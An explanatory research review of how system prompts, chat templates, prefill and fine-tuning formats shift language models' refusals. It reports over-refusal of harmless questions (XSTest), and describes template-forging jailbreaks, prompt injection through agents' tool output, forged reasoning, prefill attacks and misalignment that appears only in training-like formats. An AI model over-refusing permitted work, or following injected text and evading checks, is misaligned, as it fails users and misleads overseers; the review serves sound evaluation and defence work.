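When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, the chat models came with a system prompt that told them to be helpful, respectful and honest, and to answer safely. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested the 70B model with and without this prompt. Its test set has 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. Refusing the harmless questions is over-refusal, which the paper calls exaggerated safety.

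Röttger and colleagues labelled every answer themselves. They counted an answer as a partial refusal if it mixed refusal with help, for example by declining to discuss killing time at an airport but then suggesting ways to pass it. They also tested Mistral 7B, which Mistral had deliberately left unmoderated, with and without a "guardrail" system prompt. The table shows the percentage of questions each model refused.

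| Model and system prompt | Harmless, full refusal | Harmless, partial refusal | Unsafe, full refusal | Unsafe, partial refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original prompt | 38.0 | 21.6 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0 | 15.6 | 97.5 | 2.5 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8 | 0.8 | 23.5 | 12.5 |
| Mistral 7B, guardrail prompt | 9.6 | 9.2 | 87.5 | 9.0 |

Llama 2's prompt made almost no difference on unsafe questions, because the model did not fully answer any of them with or without it. The prompt mainly affected responses to harmless questions. With it, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that put violence or crime in a safe context, such as a video game. Without it, the model still refused 15. For Mistral, the prompt caused most of the refusals, and it increased refusals of unsafe questions much more than refusals of harmless ones.

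The method of judging refusals affected the measured rates more than the direction of the guardrail's effect. A search for refusal phrases gave Mistral a refusal rate of 7.5% on unsafe questions without the guardrail and 67.0% with it. Both rates were well below the human counts, but the increase was similar, at about 60 points by phrase search and 64 by human count.

According to Röttger and colleagues, Meta then removed the default system prompt in response to an early version of their paper and other criticism. In its notice, copied on the code-hosting platform OpenI, Meta attributes false refusals to causes such as "overly broad instructions to be cautious". It recommends leaving the prompt out by default and advises developers to keep using safety classifiers.

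*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta ran all the evaluations in Llama 2's technical report with the safety prompt. Once that prompt was no longer the default, the published results no longer described the default set-up.

Lyu and colleagues mainly study safety prompts in fine-tuning, but they also report results for the original Llama 2 7B. They tested it on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 direct harmful requests from categories in which fine-tuned models often fail. With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0% with the safety prompt and 2.75% (11 requests) without it. The prompt also lowered the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 20.3% to 6.5%.

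### More refusals or better judgement?

A system prompt can raise the refusal rate on harmful requests in two ways. The model may distinguish harmful from harmless requests better, or it may simply refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe ones. Then

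d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) ≈ 1. A higher d′ means refusals better separate unsafe from safe requests. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote eight kinds of system prompt, including ones that favoured direct answers, refusals or requests for clarification. They wrote each kind at three levels of detail. Ten open-weight models answered 850 requests from HarmBench and XSTest under each prompt. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30 requests each because of the cost.

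All 13 models refused more readily under the refusal prompts (average c = 0.302) than under the direct-answer prompts (average c = 0.553). A model with an average d′ of about 2.4 would refuse roughly 81% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones under the refusal prompts, compared with 74% and 4% under the direct-answer prompts. The kind of prompt had a smaller and less consistent effect on d′. More detailed prompts, especially ones that specified what to do in doubtful cases, also lowered c without significantly changing d′.

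These estimates depend on a weak judge. Llama 3.1 8B labelled the answers without seeing the requests. It classified about a third of the answers as asking for clarification, which the analysis counts as non-refusals. A human rater's labels matched the judge's on 68.6% of 105 answers from the three frontier models.

Gupta and Tanwisuth's conclusion can be checked by applying the same formulas to XSTest's human labels. With only full refusals counted, and with their correction for rates near 0% or 100%, Llama 2's safety prompt lowered c from −0.4 to −1.1. It also lowered d′ from 3.0 to 2.7, but that difference is well within sampling noise, so the result fits their conclusion. Mistral's guardrail prompt fits less well, because it lowered c from 1.5 to 0.1 and also raised d′ from 1.6 to 2.4. A safety prompt may improve discrimination in models with little safety training and mainly shift the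 threshold in models with a lot of it.

Newer experiments also find that the effect of safety-focused system prompts on over-refusal varies. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that system prompts emphasising safety made over-refusal worse. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) split harmful requests into fragments, so the harm became apparent only once the model combined them. A system prompt asking the model to consider the potential harm of the combined information improved safety in all three models tested. Its effect on 100 harmless but sensitive queries depended on the model.

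### Neutral instructions

A system prompt can affect refusals even if it does not mention safety. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*, an ICML 2026 paper, finds that adding neutral instructions can make models of various types and sizes refuse harmful requests less often. The researchers explain that training rewards models both for following instructions and for being safe, and these aims can conflict. They also found signs that neutral instructions shift Qwen3-1.7B's internal representation of refusal.

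Evaluators often test a model with no system prompt or a one-line one, while an operator's prompt may contain many rules about tone, length and format, which an evaluator might leave out as irrelevant to safety. If neutral instructions weaken refusal, leaving them out would make the product look safer than it is. The result also complicates using an empty system prompt as a baseline, because a safety prompt adds instructions as well as a message about safety. A better comparison would include a neutral prompt of similar length.

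### Default prompts and missing system roles

Some templates, such as the Qwen2.5 template described earlier, add a default system prompt when the conversation doesn't begin with a system message. Some do this only if a setting allows it.

A default system prompt can change a model's behaviour even when the prompt isn't about safety. A developer working on Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications with Llama, found that the default system prompt for Llama 3.2 made the model prone to calling tools when a task did not need them. The developer proposed an option to replace the default.

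Even plain facts in the system turn can make a test harder to repeat. In Meta's example of the Llama 3.1 format, the system turn begins with the model's knowledge cutoff date and the current date. If the software fills in the real date, the same messages produce a different rendered prompt each day. An evaluator who wants to reproduce a rendered prompt exactly has to keep the date constant, although changing it would probably have little effect on refusals.

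Template code can also stop a system message from reaching the model. *Update chat template*, by Hugging Face employee pcuenq, describes a change to the template of a Llama model that accepts images. The updated template supported system prompts alongside images, but only when the user supplied the prompt. Under the older template, an operator who had tested a safety prompt only on text could not have assumed that it would also apply to images.

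Other formats have no separate system turn. Gemma 2 has only user and model turns, so an operator has to put instructions in a user message. Llama 2 puts the system text inside the first user turn, between special markers. When an evaluator compares several models "with the same system prompt", the text may therefore be in a separate turn for one model and in the user's turn for another.

### The same information in the system or user turn

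Moving information between turns can change a model's answers. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google which demographic group the user belonged to. They put this information in either the system prompt or the user's message, and asked each model to describe 50 demographic groups.

A separate program scored how negative each description was. For each group described, Neumann and colleagues subtracted the lowest score across users from the highest, then averaged the differences. A larger average means the descriptions depended more on who was asking. For five of the six models, the average was higher when the information about the user was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The difference between the two placements was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and practically zero for GPT-4o mini.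 For example, Claude described centrists as defenders of an unequal status quo when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but gave a neutral description when the user's own message did.

The models also ranked cases for scarce resources, such as organ transplants. In all six models except Claude 3.5 Haiku, explicit information about the user changed the ranking more when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

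However, the comparison does not isolate position. The system prompt identified the user's group and instructed the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message contained only "I am" followed by the group. Some of the effect may come from that extra instruction. The experiment also provides little evidence about refusals, because the system prompt in both conditions instructed the models not to refuse.

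A direct test would put the same safety instruction in the system turn in one condition and in the user turn in the other, then count refusals of harmful and harmless requests in each. The result could well depend on how strongly the developer trained the model to prioritize system messages.

### How a reasoning switch changes the prompt

In Qwen3, turning reasoning off adds tokens to the end of the rendered prompt. If x is the prompt with reasoning on, the prompt with reasoning off is

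x′ = x + t₁ + t₂

where t₁ opens a reasoning passage and t₂ closes it, with only blank lines between them. With reasoning on, the model normally writes the opening mark and its reasoning itself. With the empty passage already in place, it goes straight to the answer. The switch is in effect a prefill that the template writes.

OpenAI's harmony format sets the level of effort in the system message instead. These models process each token using only the tokens before it, so Qwen3's switch, which comes after the user's message, leaves the activations on that message unchanged. Harmony's setting can affect every activation from the system message onwards. Switching reasoning modes therefore changes the input differently in the two families.

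The reasoning setting also affects what the judge must assess. A model may discuss harmful details in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. A judge that reads everything could count this as harmful, while one that reads only the final answer would count it as a refusal. If output length is limited, long reasoning can also reach the limit before the answer begins. The evaluator might then record the missing answer as a refusal, or as a success for the attacker if the judge looks only for refusal phrases.

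None of the refusal rates above come from testing the same chat model with reasoning on and off, so they can't be used to estimate this effect. The closest evidence concerns text at the start of the answer. In the ChatBug tests, prefilling the answer with agreement to the request raised Llama 3 8B's ASR from zero to more than 80%, but an empty reasoning passage does not express agreement. In the Olmo experiment, both arrangements of the opening word made the model's output more like reasoning, yet one led to almost no harmful answers and the other to many, so resembling reasoning did not by itself determine whether the model refused.

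The reasoning setting could also explain why, in the template-replacement tests, Qwen3 8B had a much higher ASR in ChatML than without a template, although its own format is a variety of ChatML. A plain ChatML prompt has no empty reasoning passage, so the model can still reason even if the tester has switched reasoning off in the usual template. The two prompts might have differed in reasoning mode as well as in layout. Repeating the test with and without the empty passage would show whether this was the cause.

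### Comparing the effects

Of these changes, system prompts have the largest measured effect on chat models' refusals. Mistral's guardrail prompt raised full refusals of unsafe questions by 64 points, while removing Llama 3 8B's template raised its ASR by 50 points in Jiang and colleagues' tests. But the Mistral model was unmoderated, and a prompt can add far more refusals to such a model than to one that already refuses nearly everything. Across the mostly newer models that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested, refusal prompts and direct-answer prompts differed by the equivalent of only about seven points on unsafe requests.

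The closest figures for layout changes in chat models come from rewording and translation, which usually changed average rates by a few points but altered the outcome for many individual requests. Those figures are not a reliable upper limit, because the Olmo result shows that punctuation and whitespace can have a very large effect in at least one base model. There is no comparable figure for the reasoning switch. Its effect is worth measuring because it may matter more than a layout change, since it determines whether the model writes a long passage before answering.

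The studies also disagree about how deeply a safety prompt affects a model. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared activations in 17 models with and without various system prompts. On average, safety instructions noticeably changed 7.3% of a model's layers, hardly more than minimal instructions did, while instructions to adopt a persona changed 50.3%. Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety prompts but don't act on them deeply.

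The difference from the large changes on XSTest probably comes from the choice of questions. Usama and Chang used 100 general queries about facts, reasoning and creative writing. A safety prompt has little to change in the answers to such queries, while a persona changes the style of every answer. XSTest consists entirely of questions that are unsafe or look unsafe. A safety prompt could leave most ordinary answers unchanged and still change many decisions about whether to refuse, so measurements on general queries can't replace counting refusals on sensitive ones.

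## Experiments in which an attacker controls or imitates the template

An attacker's access to the prompt determines how much of the template they can change, so an attack success rate (ASR) from these experiments applies only to products that give users or outsiders the same access.

### Three levels of access

Someone who runs a model's weights controls the whole rendered prompt. They can rewrite the template, drop the system prompt and write the start of the answer. They can also switch off any separate filter. Struppek and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models therefore have to rely mainly on the refusals they trained into the model.

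Customers of a hosted model send it requests through an API, an interface for programs. They fill in fields such as the messages, system prompt and tool descriptions, and the provider's software renders these into the prompt. Some services also accept a prefill. Customers usually cannot change the role tokens or delimiters, although Azure's old GPT-3.5 service let them write the entire prompt.

An outsider controls only some of the text that the model will read, such as a web page or an email opened by an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks). The serving software labels this text as tool output, but the outsider can try to make it look like something else, such as a new message from the user. Planting instructions in such text is called prompt injection. People typing into a chat window can imitate the template too, so nearly every product gives attackers at least this level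 of access.

### New limits for API customers

Anthropic removed several options for API customers in 2026, starting with prefill. The *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, does not support prefill. On Claude Haiku 5.5, released on October 7, a request with a prefill can return an error.

Another restriction protects the earlier part of a conversation. The API gives customers the model's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which they send back with their next message. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now returns an error if the system prompt, tools or earlier messages have changed since the model produced that reasoning. This check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, but only to accounts created since August 31 on four slightly older models.

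Anthropic introduced the check to make distillation harder, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output. A customer could get Claude to print its hidden reasoning by editing the part of the conversation that came before a reasoning block. The check also limits template attacks, because customers can no longer rewrite the context and keep the reasoning. They can still send an edited conversation if they let the API drop the reasoning blocks.

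A test script that rewrites earlier turns may therefore fail, or it may run without reasoning that the model would have had in the product. Client software can also change the prompt. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes an update to a library for building agents. If a conversation ends with an assistant message and the model does not support prefill, the library adds a user message. An old prefill test run through this library with such a model would no longer test prefill, and the tester would see no error.

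Anthropic still tests prefill, and found Claude Sonnet 5 slightly more susceptible to prefill and harmful system prompts than Sonnet 4.6, although Sonnet 5 did better on most alignment measures. According to Agno, Claude models from 4.6 onwards do not support prefill, so the prefill result comes from a test that ordinary customers cannot run.

### Searching for the most damaging template

Shen and colleagues tested what an attacker with full control of the template can achieve. Their program, TemplateFuzz, adapts fuzzing, which finds software faults by trying many automatically altered inputs. It starts from the model's own template and uses a language model to write variants. In each round it tests a new template on AdvBench's 520 harmful requests and on exam questions from MMLU. Templates that raise the ASR without lowering accuracy become starting points for later rounds.

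The attack ran for 100 rounds on each of twelve open models. With unaltered templates, eleven of the models had an attack success rate (ASR) below 3%, and DeepSeek 7B's was 11.7%. The best template for each model raised the average ASR to 90.5%. The paper's headline figure of 98.2% is the share of requests for which at least one of the five best templates got a harmful answer. Accuracy fell by only 1.1% on average. Larger models were hardly safer. The six with 13 to 70 billion parameters had an average ASR of 86.3% with the best template.

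Shen and colleagues object that ChatBug's cruder changes don't show which part of the template matters and often make the answers useless to an attacker. Those changes lowered accuracy by more than 9.5% on average. TemplateFuzz can restrict its search to one part of the template. On Llama 2 7B, the best template had an attack success rate of 27.3% when TemplateFuzz could change only the role tokens, and 55.2% when it could change only the delimiters.

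The criticism is fair if the aim is to measure what an attacker can get. It matters less for accidental mismatches, because an evaluator who forgets to apply the template makes the same crude change, and the loss of accuracy is part of the effect of that mistake.

Some of TemplateFuzz's lead over ChatBug comes from having more attempts, because ChatBug had only six fixed variants. GPTFuzzer and TurboFuzzLLM, which rewrite the request instead of the template, had the same number of queries as TemplateFuzz and reached average ASRs of about 69% and 68%. In a separate test on 50 questions, GPTFuzzer and TemplateFuzz both averaged about nine queries per success, excluding failures, but GPTFuzzer succeeded on 8 questions and TemplateFuzz on 45.

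There is also no measurement of what repeated attempts with the unaltered template would achieve. Struppek and colleagues included such a baseline in their prefill study. They tried 23 kinds of prefill in five versions each, and also sent every request 115 times without a prefill. In those attempts without a prefill, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. Comparing the prefills with a single plain attempt would have overstated their effect, because repeated attempts alone could produce some of the same successes.

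TemplateFuzz uses the same phrase-based judge as the ChatBug reruns. On 520 answers labelled by hand, Shen and colleagues report that the judge flagged 92.7% of the harmful answers and 8.0% of the others. Under the usual definitions, those rates would put overall accuracy between 92.0% and 92.7%, which is inconsistent with the 88.3% they report.

False alarms matter most for the five-template figure. If the judge has an 8% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent, a request on which all five templates failed would still be counted as a success about a third of the time. The search also uses this judge, so it may select templates whose answers the judge overrates. Scoring the final templates with a different judge would test this.

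The program chose and scored its templates on the same 520 requests. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 templates could inflate the ASR by a few percentage points through chance, but neither this nor the judge's reported error rate is large enough to explain a rise from below 3% to about 90%. The templates might not work as well on requests unlike AdvBench's.

### Imitating the template

Shen and colleagues also tested five commercial models whose templates they could not change: GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen-Plus and two DeepSeek models. They imitated altered templates in the prompt text, using the formats of related open models as a basis. On 100 AdvBench requests, the best imitation for each model had an ASR between 40% and 100%, with an average of 63% across the models. The average rose to 90% when an attack counted as successful if any of the model's five best imitations worked.

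These rates do not isolate the effect of the imitated structure. An altered template can contain new wording as well as new markers, and the wording alone might cause the model to comply. A researcher would have to send the same words without the markers to separate the two effects.

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) planted instructions in agents' tool output, either as plain text or with markers imitating a chat template. They measured ASR as the share of planted instructions that the agent carried out. Across six open models, the markers raised the average ASR from 5.2% to 32.1% on AgentDojo and from 15.1% to 45.9% on InjecAgent, two benchmarks of prompt injection.

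The effect varied greatly between models. On InjecAgent, imitating the model's template raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 0.0% to 57.3% for GLM-4.5, but only from 16.5% to 17.7% for Grok-2, whose template has weak role delimiters. A template from a different model usually worked less well than the target's own, and on InjecAgent it was often worse than plain text. Closed models were also vulnerable, even though their templates are secret. Text in Qwen3's format raised GPT-4o's ASR on InjecAgent from 9.6% to 31.7%.

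### Writing style and role confusion

Ye and colleagues argue that imitation works because models infer who is speaking from how a text is written, and then give the text that speaker's authority. They call this role confusion. To test it, they had a language model write text in the style of the target model's reasoning and placed that text in a user message or tool output.

Forged reasoning was tested on six OpenAI models from 2025, using the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks had attack success rates (ASRs) of 0% to 4%. With forged reasoning, the ASR exceeded 80% for o4-mini and both gpt-oss models, and was between 17% and 52% for the three GPT-5 models. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), which suggests that the quality of the argument mattered little. When a language model rephrased the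 forgeries to remove the reasoning style but keep the argument, the average ASR fell from 61% to 10%.

Ye and colleagues then applied their role probes, which they had trained on neutral text under different role labels, to a short conversation about gardening. The probe for gpt-oss-20b assigned the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% without any role labels and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as user text.

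The result was similar for users' text from 200 real conversations, in tests on four models with about 20 to 120 billion parameters. When this text was relabelled as tool output, the probes still gave it a 76% to 88% probability of being user text. Style therefore influenced the probes much more than the actual label did.

The probe's readings also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues grouped 626 attempts, with and without the reasoning style, by how strongly the probe classified the inserted text as reasoning. The ASR was 9% in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. For 1,000 instructions planted in web pages, the ASR rose from 2% to 70% as the probe classified the instruction more strongly as user text.

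They conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's internal representations, which is a stronger claim than the probes support. The probes show that style and role labels change the activations in similar ways, but a different probe might still recover the true label from the same activations. Markers also affect behavior, since Chang and colleagues found that adding them to a planted instruction made agents much more likely to follow it.

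The two sets of results are compatible if models combine several cues. Ye and colleagues found that stating in plain text that a passage came from the user made the probe more likely to classify it as user text. For system text, position mattered more than labels. The probe's "system" reading fell as the text continued, and inserting new system labels did not restore it. Combining cues could also explain why Llama 3 kept refusing in borrowed templates, even though it received their markers as ordinary text.

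But role confusion does not fully explain the effect of removing a template. A harmful request without its template still reads like a user's message, yet Llama 3 gave harmful answers to half of these requests. Refusal must depend on something else missing from the bare prompt, possibly the part of the template that cues the model to answer.

### Worst cases and accidents

Let ASR(t) be the attack success rate with template t. A search over a set of templates S finds

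worst case = max ASR(t), for t in S

The average effect of accidental mismatches depends on how often each one occurs:

average = Σ p(t) × ASR(t)

where p(t) is the share of mismatched deployments that use template t. The worst case can be close to 100% even if nearly every template in S is harmless. Counting success by any of five templates raises the figure further. If each template worked on a different fifth of the requests, each would have an ASR of 20%, but together they would have one of 100%.

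The two formulas also cover different templates. TemplateFuzz generates variants meant to produce harmful answers, and some contain wording that no configuration error would add. Shen and colleagues tested six models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and found an average ASR of 94.7% with the best searched templates. For fixed changes, the averages were 34.8% with no template, 16.2% with ChatML and 17.5% with Vicuna's format. These three figures are closer to what an accident might produce, but estimating the true average would require knowing how often each mistake happens.

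The searched rate applies when someone who wants harmful answers runs an open-weight model. It can also apply when an attacker has secretly altered a product's template. It does not apply when a company serves ordinary users with a slightly wrong template. For a hosted API, the relevant worst case covers only the fields that customers can set. For an agent that reads web pages, it covers text planted by outsiders.

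A low worst-case rate would be useful to all of them, because if a thorough search found no damaging template, accidental mismatches of the kinds it covered would be unlikely to do much harm.

### Defences and their costs

Chang and colleagues tested two programs that detect prompt injection and three defences that change the agent's prompt, for example by repeating the user's instructions. The detectors lowered the attack success rate, but they removed the entire tool output whenever they flagged any of it, so agents completed fewer of their users' tasks. The prompt-based defences mostly failed, and template imitation succeeded more often against agents using them than plain-text injection did against undefended agents.

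A filter that removes only exact template markers from incoming text would miss any that had been altered. In all three models that Chang and colleagues tested, imitations with slightly damaged markers still worked better than plain text.

Shen and colleagues suggest training models on many different templates but did not test the idea. The closest evidence is the ChatBug experiment in which fine-tuning on mismatched formats nearly eliminated harmful answers in Vicuna but made it less helpful. Ye and colleagues warn that teaching a model to recognise known attacks has further drawbacks. A model that cannot distinguish its own reasoning from an imitation has to treat both as untrustworthy, and an agent trained to treat every file upload as suspicious may refuse one that its user wants. They did not measure the size of either effect.

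Newer models may resist attacks from outsiders better than the models in these experiments. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, but an overall score does not show how well the model resists template imitation specifically.

Restricting the API blocks some attacks without relying on the model to recognise them, but it can break existing software. Agno reports that the loss of prefill caused silent failures and malformed requests. Developers whose software edits earlier turns can drop reasoning blocks as a stopgap, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of tokens the model produces.

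Developers cannot impose such restrictions on open weights that people run themselves. Struppek and colleagues tested six large recent open models on 179 clearly harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only when two judges agreed. The most effective kind of prefill had an attack success rate of 74% for GLM-4.7 and over 90% for four of the other models. Those four included Kimi K2 Thinking, which had been one of the most reliable at refusing without a prefill.

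## Experiments that fine-tune in one template and test in another

Developers often fine-tune a released chat model on their own data before serving it to users. Even harmless data can make the model refuse fewer harmful requests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) links this damage to new content, because training a model on its own answers did much less harm than training it on human-written answers to the same questions. The template also matters, and the one used in fine-tuning may differ from the one used in the product or the test.

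### The matrix of training and test templates

In 2024, Lyu and colleagues varied the training and test templates independently. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. They trained three models in each of five templates and tested every model in all five.

Two of the templates were ordinary text without Llama 2's instruction marks. One had simple "Question" and "Answer" headings, and the other had the longer headings of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuning dataset. The other three templates used the instruction marks. They were a plain chat template, a chat template containing the Alpaca headings, and the plain chat template with Llama 2's safety prompt added.

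The harmful requests came from DirectHarm4, with 100 each about malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted towards the attack success rate (ASR). The table shows the average ASR (%) for each of the three chat templates used in testing.

| Training template | Tested in plain chat | Tested in Alpaca chat | Tested with safety prompt |
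|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.75 | 4.75 | 0.00 |
| Plain text | 7.83 | 9.42 | 0.42 |
| Alpaca text | 4.92 | 11.00 | 0.08 |
| Plain chat | 11.00 | 20.50 | 1.08 |
| Alpaca chat | 8.08 | 46.42 | 1.00 |
| Chat with safety prompt | 6.83 | 18.92 | 18.08 |

In every column, the model trained in the test template has the highest ASR. Developers usually keep the same template because changing it could hurt performance on the task, but here that practice did the most damage to safety. Fine-tuning and testing in the plain text template raised the ASR from 11.75% before fine-tuning to 40.08%, and doing the same in the Alpaca text template raised it from 16.25% to 57.50%.

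When Lyu and colleagues used the safety prompt in both training and testing, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0.00% to 18.08%, higher than the 11.00% for models that never received the prompt. When they trained in the plain chat template and added the safety prompt only for testing, the ASR was 1.08%.

This protection reduced accuracy somewhat. Fine-tuning in the plain chat template raised the share of correct mathematics answers from 20.32% to 33.39%. Adding the safety prompt at test time lowered it to 30.00%, still well above the original model's score.

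But a mismatch does not always help. The models trained in plain chat had an ASR of 11.00% in their own template but 20.50% in Alpaca chat. The safety prompt protected these models because it was already a safer template and fine-tuning had not weakened its effect. Perhaps a model fine-tuned with the safety prompt above thousands of answered mathematics questions learns to answer whatever follows the prompt. Lyu and colleagues suggest that models can combine a skill learned in one template with the safety constraints of another, but say they do not understand how.

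### Pure Tuning, Safe Testing

Lyu and colleagues recommend leaving the safety prompt out of fine-tuning and adding it when the model answers users, a method they call Pure Tuning, Safe Testing (PTST). They also tried it on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B, and on two other datasets, ChatDoctor (medical consultations) and OpenOrca (general questions with worked answers). The table gives the ASR on DirectHarm4 in percent. Every test used the safety prompt, and PTST training used the plain chat template.

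| Model and training data | Original model | Safety prompt in training too | PTST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 0.00 | 18.08 | 1.08 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 0.75 | 27.00 | 4.50 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 4.50 | 48.00 | 19.00 |
| Llama 2 7B, ChatDoctor | 1.05 | 3.75 | 1.50 |
| Llama 2 7B, OpenOrca | 0.75 | 21.50 | 2.50 |

PTST helped in every case but protected Mistral much less than the other models. Stopping training early was not a good substitute, because models trained and tested in the same template became less safe as they got better at mathematics.

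Safety prompts other than Meta's can also work when added only for testing. Llama 2 models fine-tuned in plain chat and tested with a reminder about responsible behaviour before and after each request had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.17% and answered 31.26% of the mathematics questions correctly. But when a model was fine-tuned with one safety prompt, testing it with another did not fully restore its safety.

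Another option is to add refusals to the training data. Lyu and colleagues mixed in 2,483 harmful requests with safe answers, which lowered the ASR on DirectHarm4 to 3.5% or less in every combination of chat templates they tried. It worked less well on 100 requests that began like a GSM8K problem and ended by asking for harmful content. With the added refusals, a model that had the safety prompt in both training and testing gave harmful answers to 12% of these, compared with 4% under PTST. The difference is only eight requests in a single run. Without the added refusals, the rates were 38% and 5%, which is much stronger evidence for PTST.

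PTST also offers limited protection against deliberate attacks. Lyu and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests with suffixes that the GCG attack had optimised against the original Llama 2. When the test included the safety prompt, the ASR was 2% for the original model and 15% for the model fine-tuned under PTST.

The loss in accuracy depends on the training template. Models trained with the Alpaca chat template dropped from 33.08% to 21.76% accuracy on mathematics when the safety prompt was added for testing. PTST works only while the operator controls the prompt.

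*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still covers PTST as a defence. It also describes BackdoorAlign, which trains the model on as few as 11 refusals that follow a secret prefix, then puts the same prefix before every user's request. BackdoorAlign deliberately ties refusal to part of the template, and it has the same weakness as PTST once users control the input.

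### How a test can miss the damage

The mismatch that protects users under PTST can mislead an evaluator. An evaluator who adds the safety prompt when testing a Llama 2 model fine-tuned in plain chat would find about four harmful answers to the 400 requests and might conclude that fine-tuning had done almost no damage. That count is correct for a product that always adds the safety prompt but far too low for one that leaves it out. Without the safety prompt, the expected number is 44, or 82 if the developer also uses the Alpaca headings.

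An easy benchmark can fail to detect a loss of safety from fine-tuning. With the plain chat template in both training and testing, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.26% on AdvBench but 11.00% on DirectHarm4.

In 2026, Budathoki and colleagues found a similar effect of the training template using distillation. In this method, a small "student" model learns partly from the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to each token. They trained the students on 15,000 ordinary instructions, either in the models' chat templates or without any control tokens, and then tested every student in its chat template.

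On HarmBench, the attack success rate (ASR) of Qwen2.5 3B was 17.7% before distillation, 17.8% after distillation without the chat template and 30.8% after distillation with it. For Gemma 2 2B on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, the three rates were 16.0%, 19.2% and 51.4%. Llama 3.2 3B became less safe either way, with HarmBench rates of 12.2%, 29.8% and 39.8%.

These results don't show that training without the chat template preserves safety in every template. In Lyu and colleagues' matrix, models trained in a text template looked fairly safe when tested in chat templates but had very high attack success rates in the template they were trained in. A student model trained without control tokens could have the same problem if its operator also serves it without them.

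The students trained without the chat template also learned less, averaging about 24 to 25 for overlap with reference answers, compared with 29 to 30 for those trained with it. Budathoki and colleagues argue that weaker learning does not explain the safety difference, because one Llama model had a lower overlap score but a higher ASR than another. But the two models were trained by different methods, so the comparison does not rule out that explanation.

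Budathoki and colleagues also gave the teacher and student different templates. For Gemma on SORRY-Bench, the ASR was 18.3% when only the student used the chat template, 16.9% when only the teacher did and 51.4% when both did. The combination seems to matter more than the student's template alone, although Budathoki and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the student's template.

Templates also affect attempts to repair a model. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a useful task mixed with 1,500 harmful examples, then applied several methods meant to restore refusals. They controlled the attack, repair and test templates separately, because someone repairing a model may not know which template the attacker used.

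In one case, the attack used Llama 2's chat template and the task was writing database queries. RESTA, which adds a "safety vector" to the weights, left an ASR of 6.3% and a task accuracy of 60.0% when the repair used the chat template. When the repair used a minimal template, the ASR was 53.1% and the accuracy was 3.6%. Guo and colleagues' own method trains the model to imitate the original model on harmful requests and the fine-tuned one on the task. Its ASR was 2.4% with the chat template and 28.3% with the minimal one, and it kept most of the accuracy with both.

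In these figures, the test template changed along with the repair template. Even the original Llama 2 had an attack success rate of 18.6% in the minimal template and 1.7% in the chat template, so part of the gap comes from the test template alone.

### Emergent misalignment and the format of the training data

The experiments so far used mostly harmless training data. A model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can start to misbehave on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and it began to praise Nazis and give dangerous advice.

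This effect is stronger when the test resembles the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that the share of misaligned answers from the original insecure-code model rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts evoked a coding context.

They then tested whether common remedies remove the misalignment or only make it harder to find. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. One condition had no system prompt, and the other had a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string, which resembles the format of the training data.

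Without the system prompt, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. With the prompt, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%, and they were already 22.3% and 31.2% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. An evaluator who asked the standard questions would have found almost nothing wrong with any of these models.

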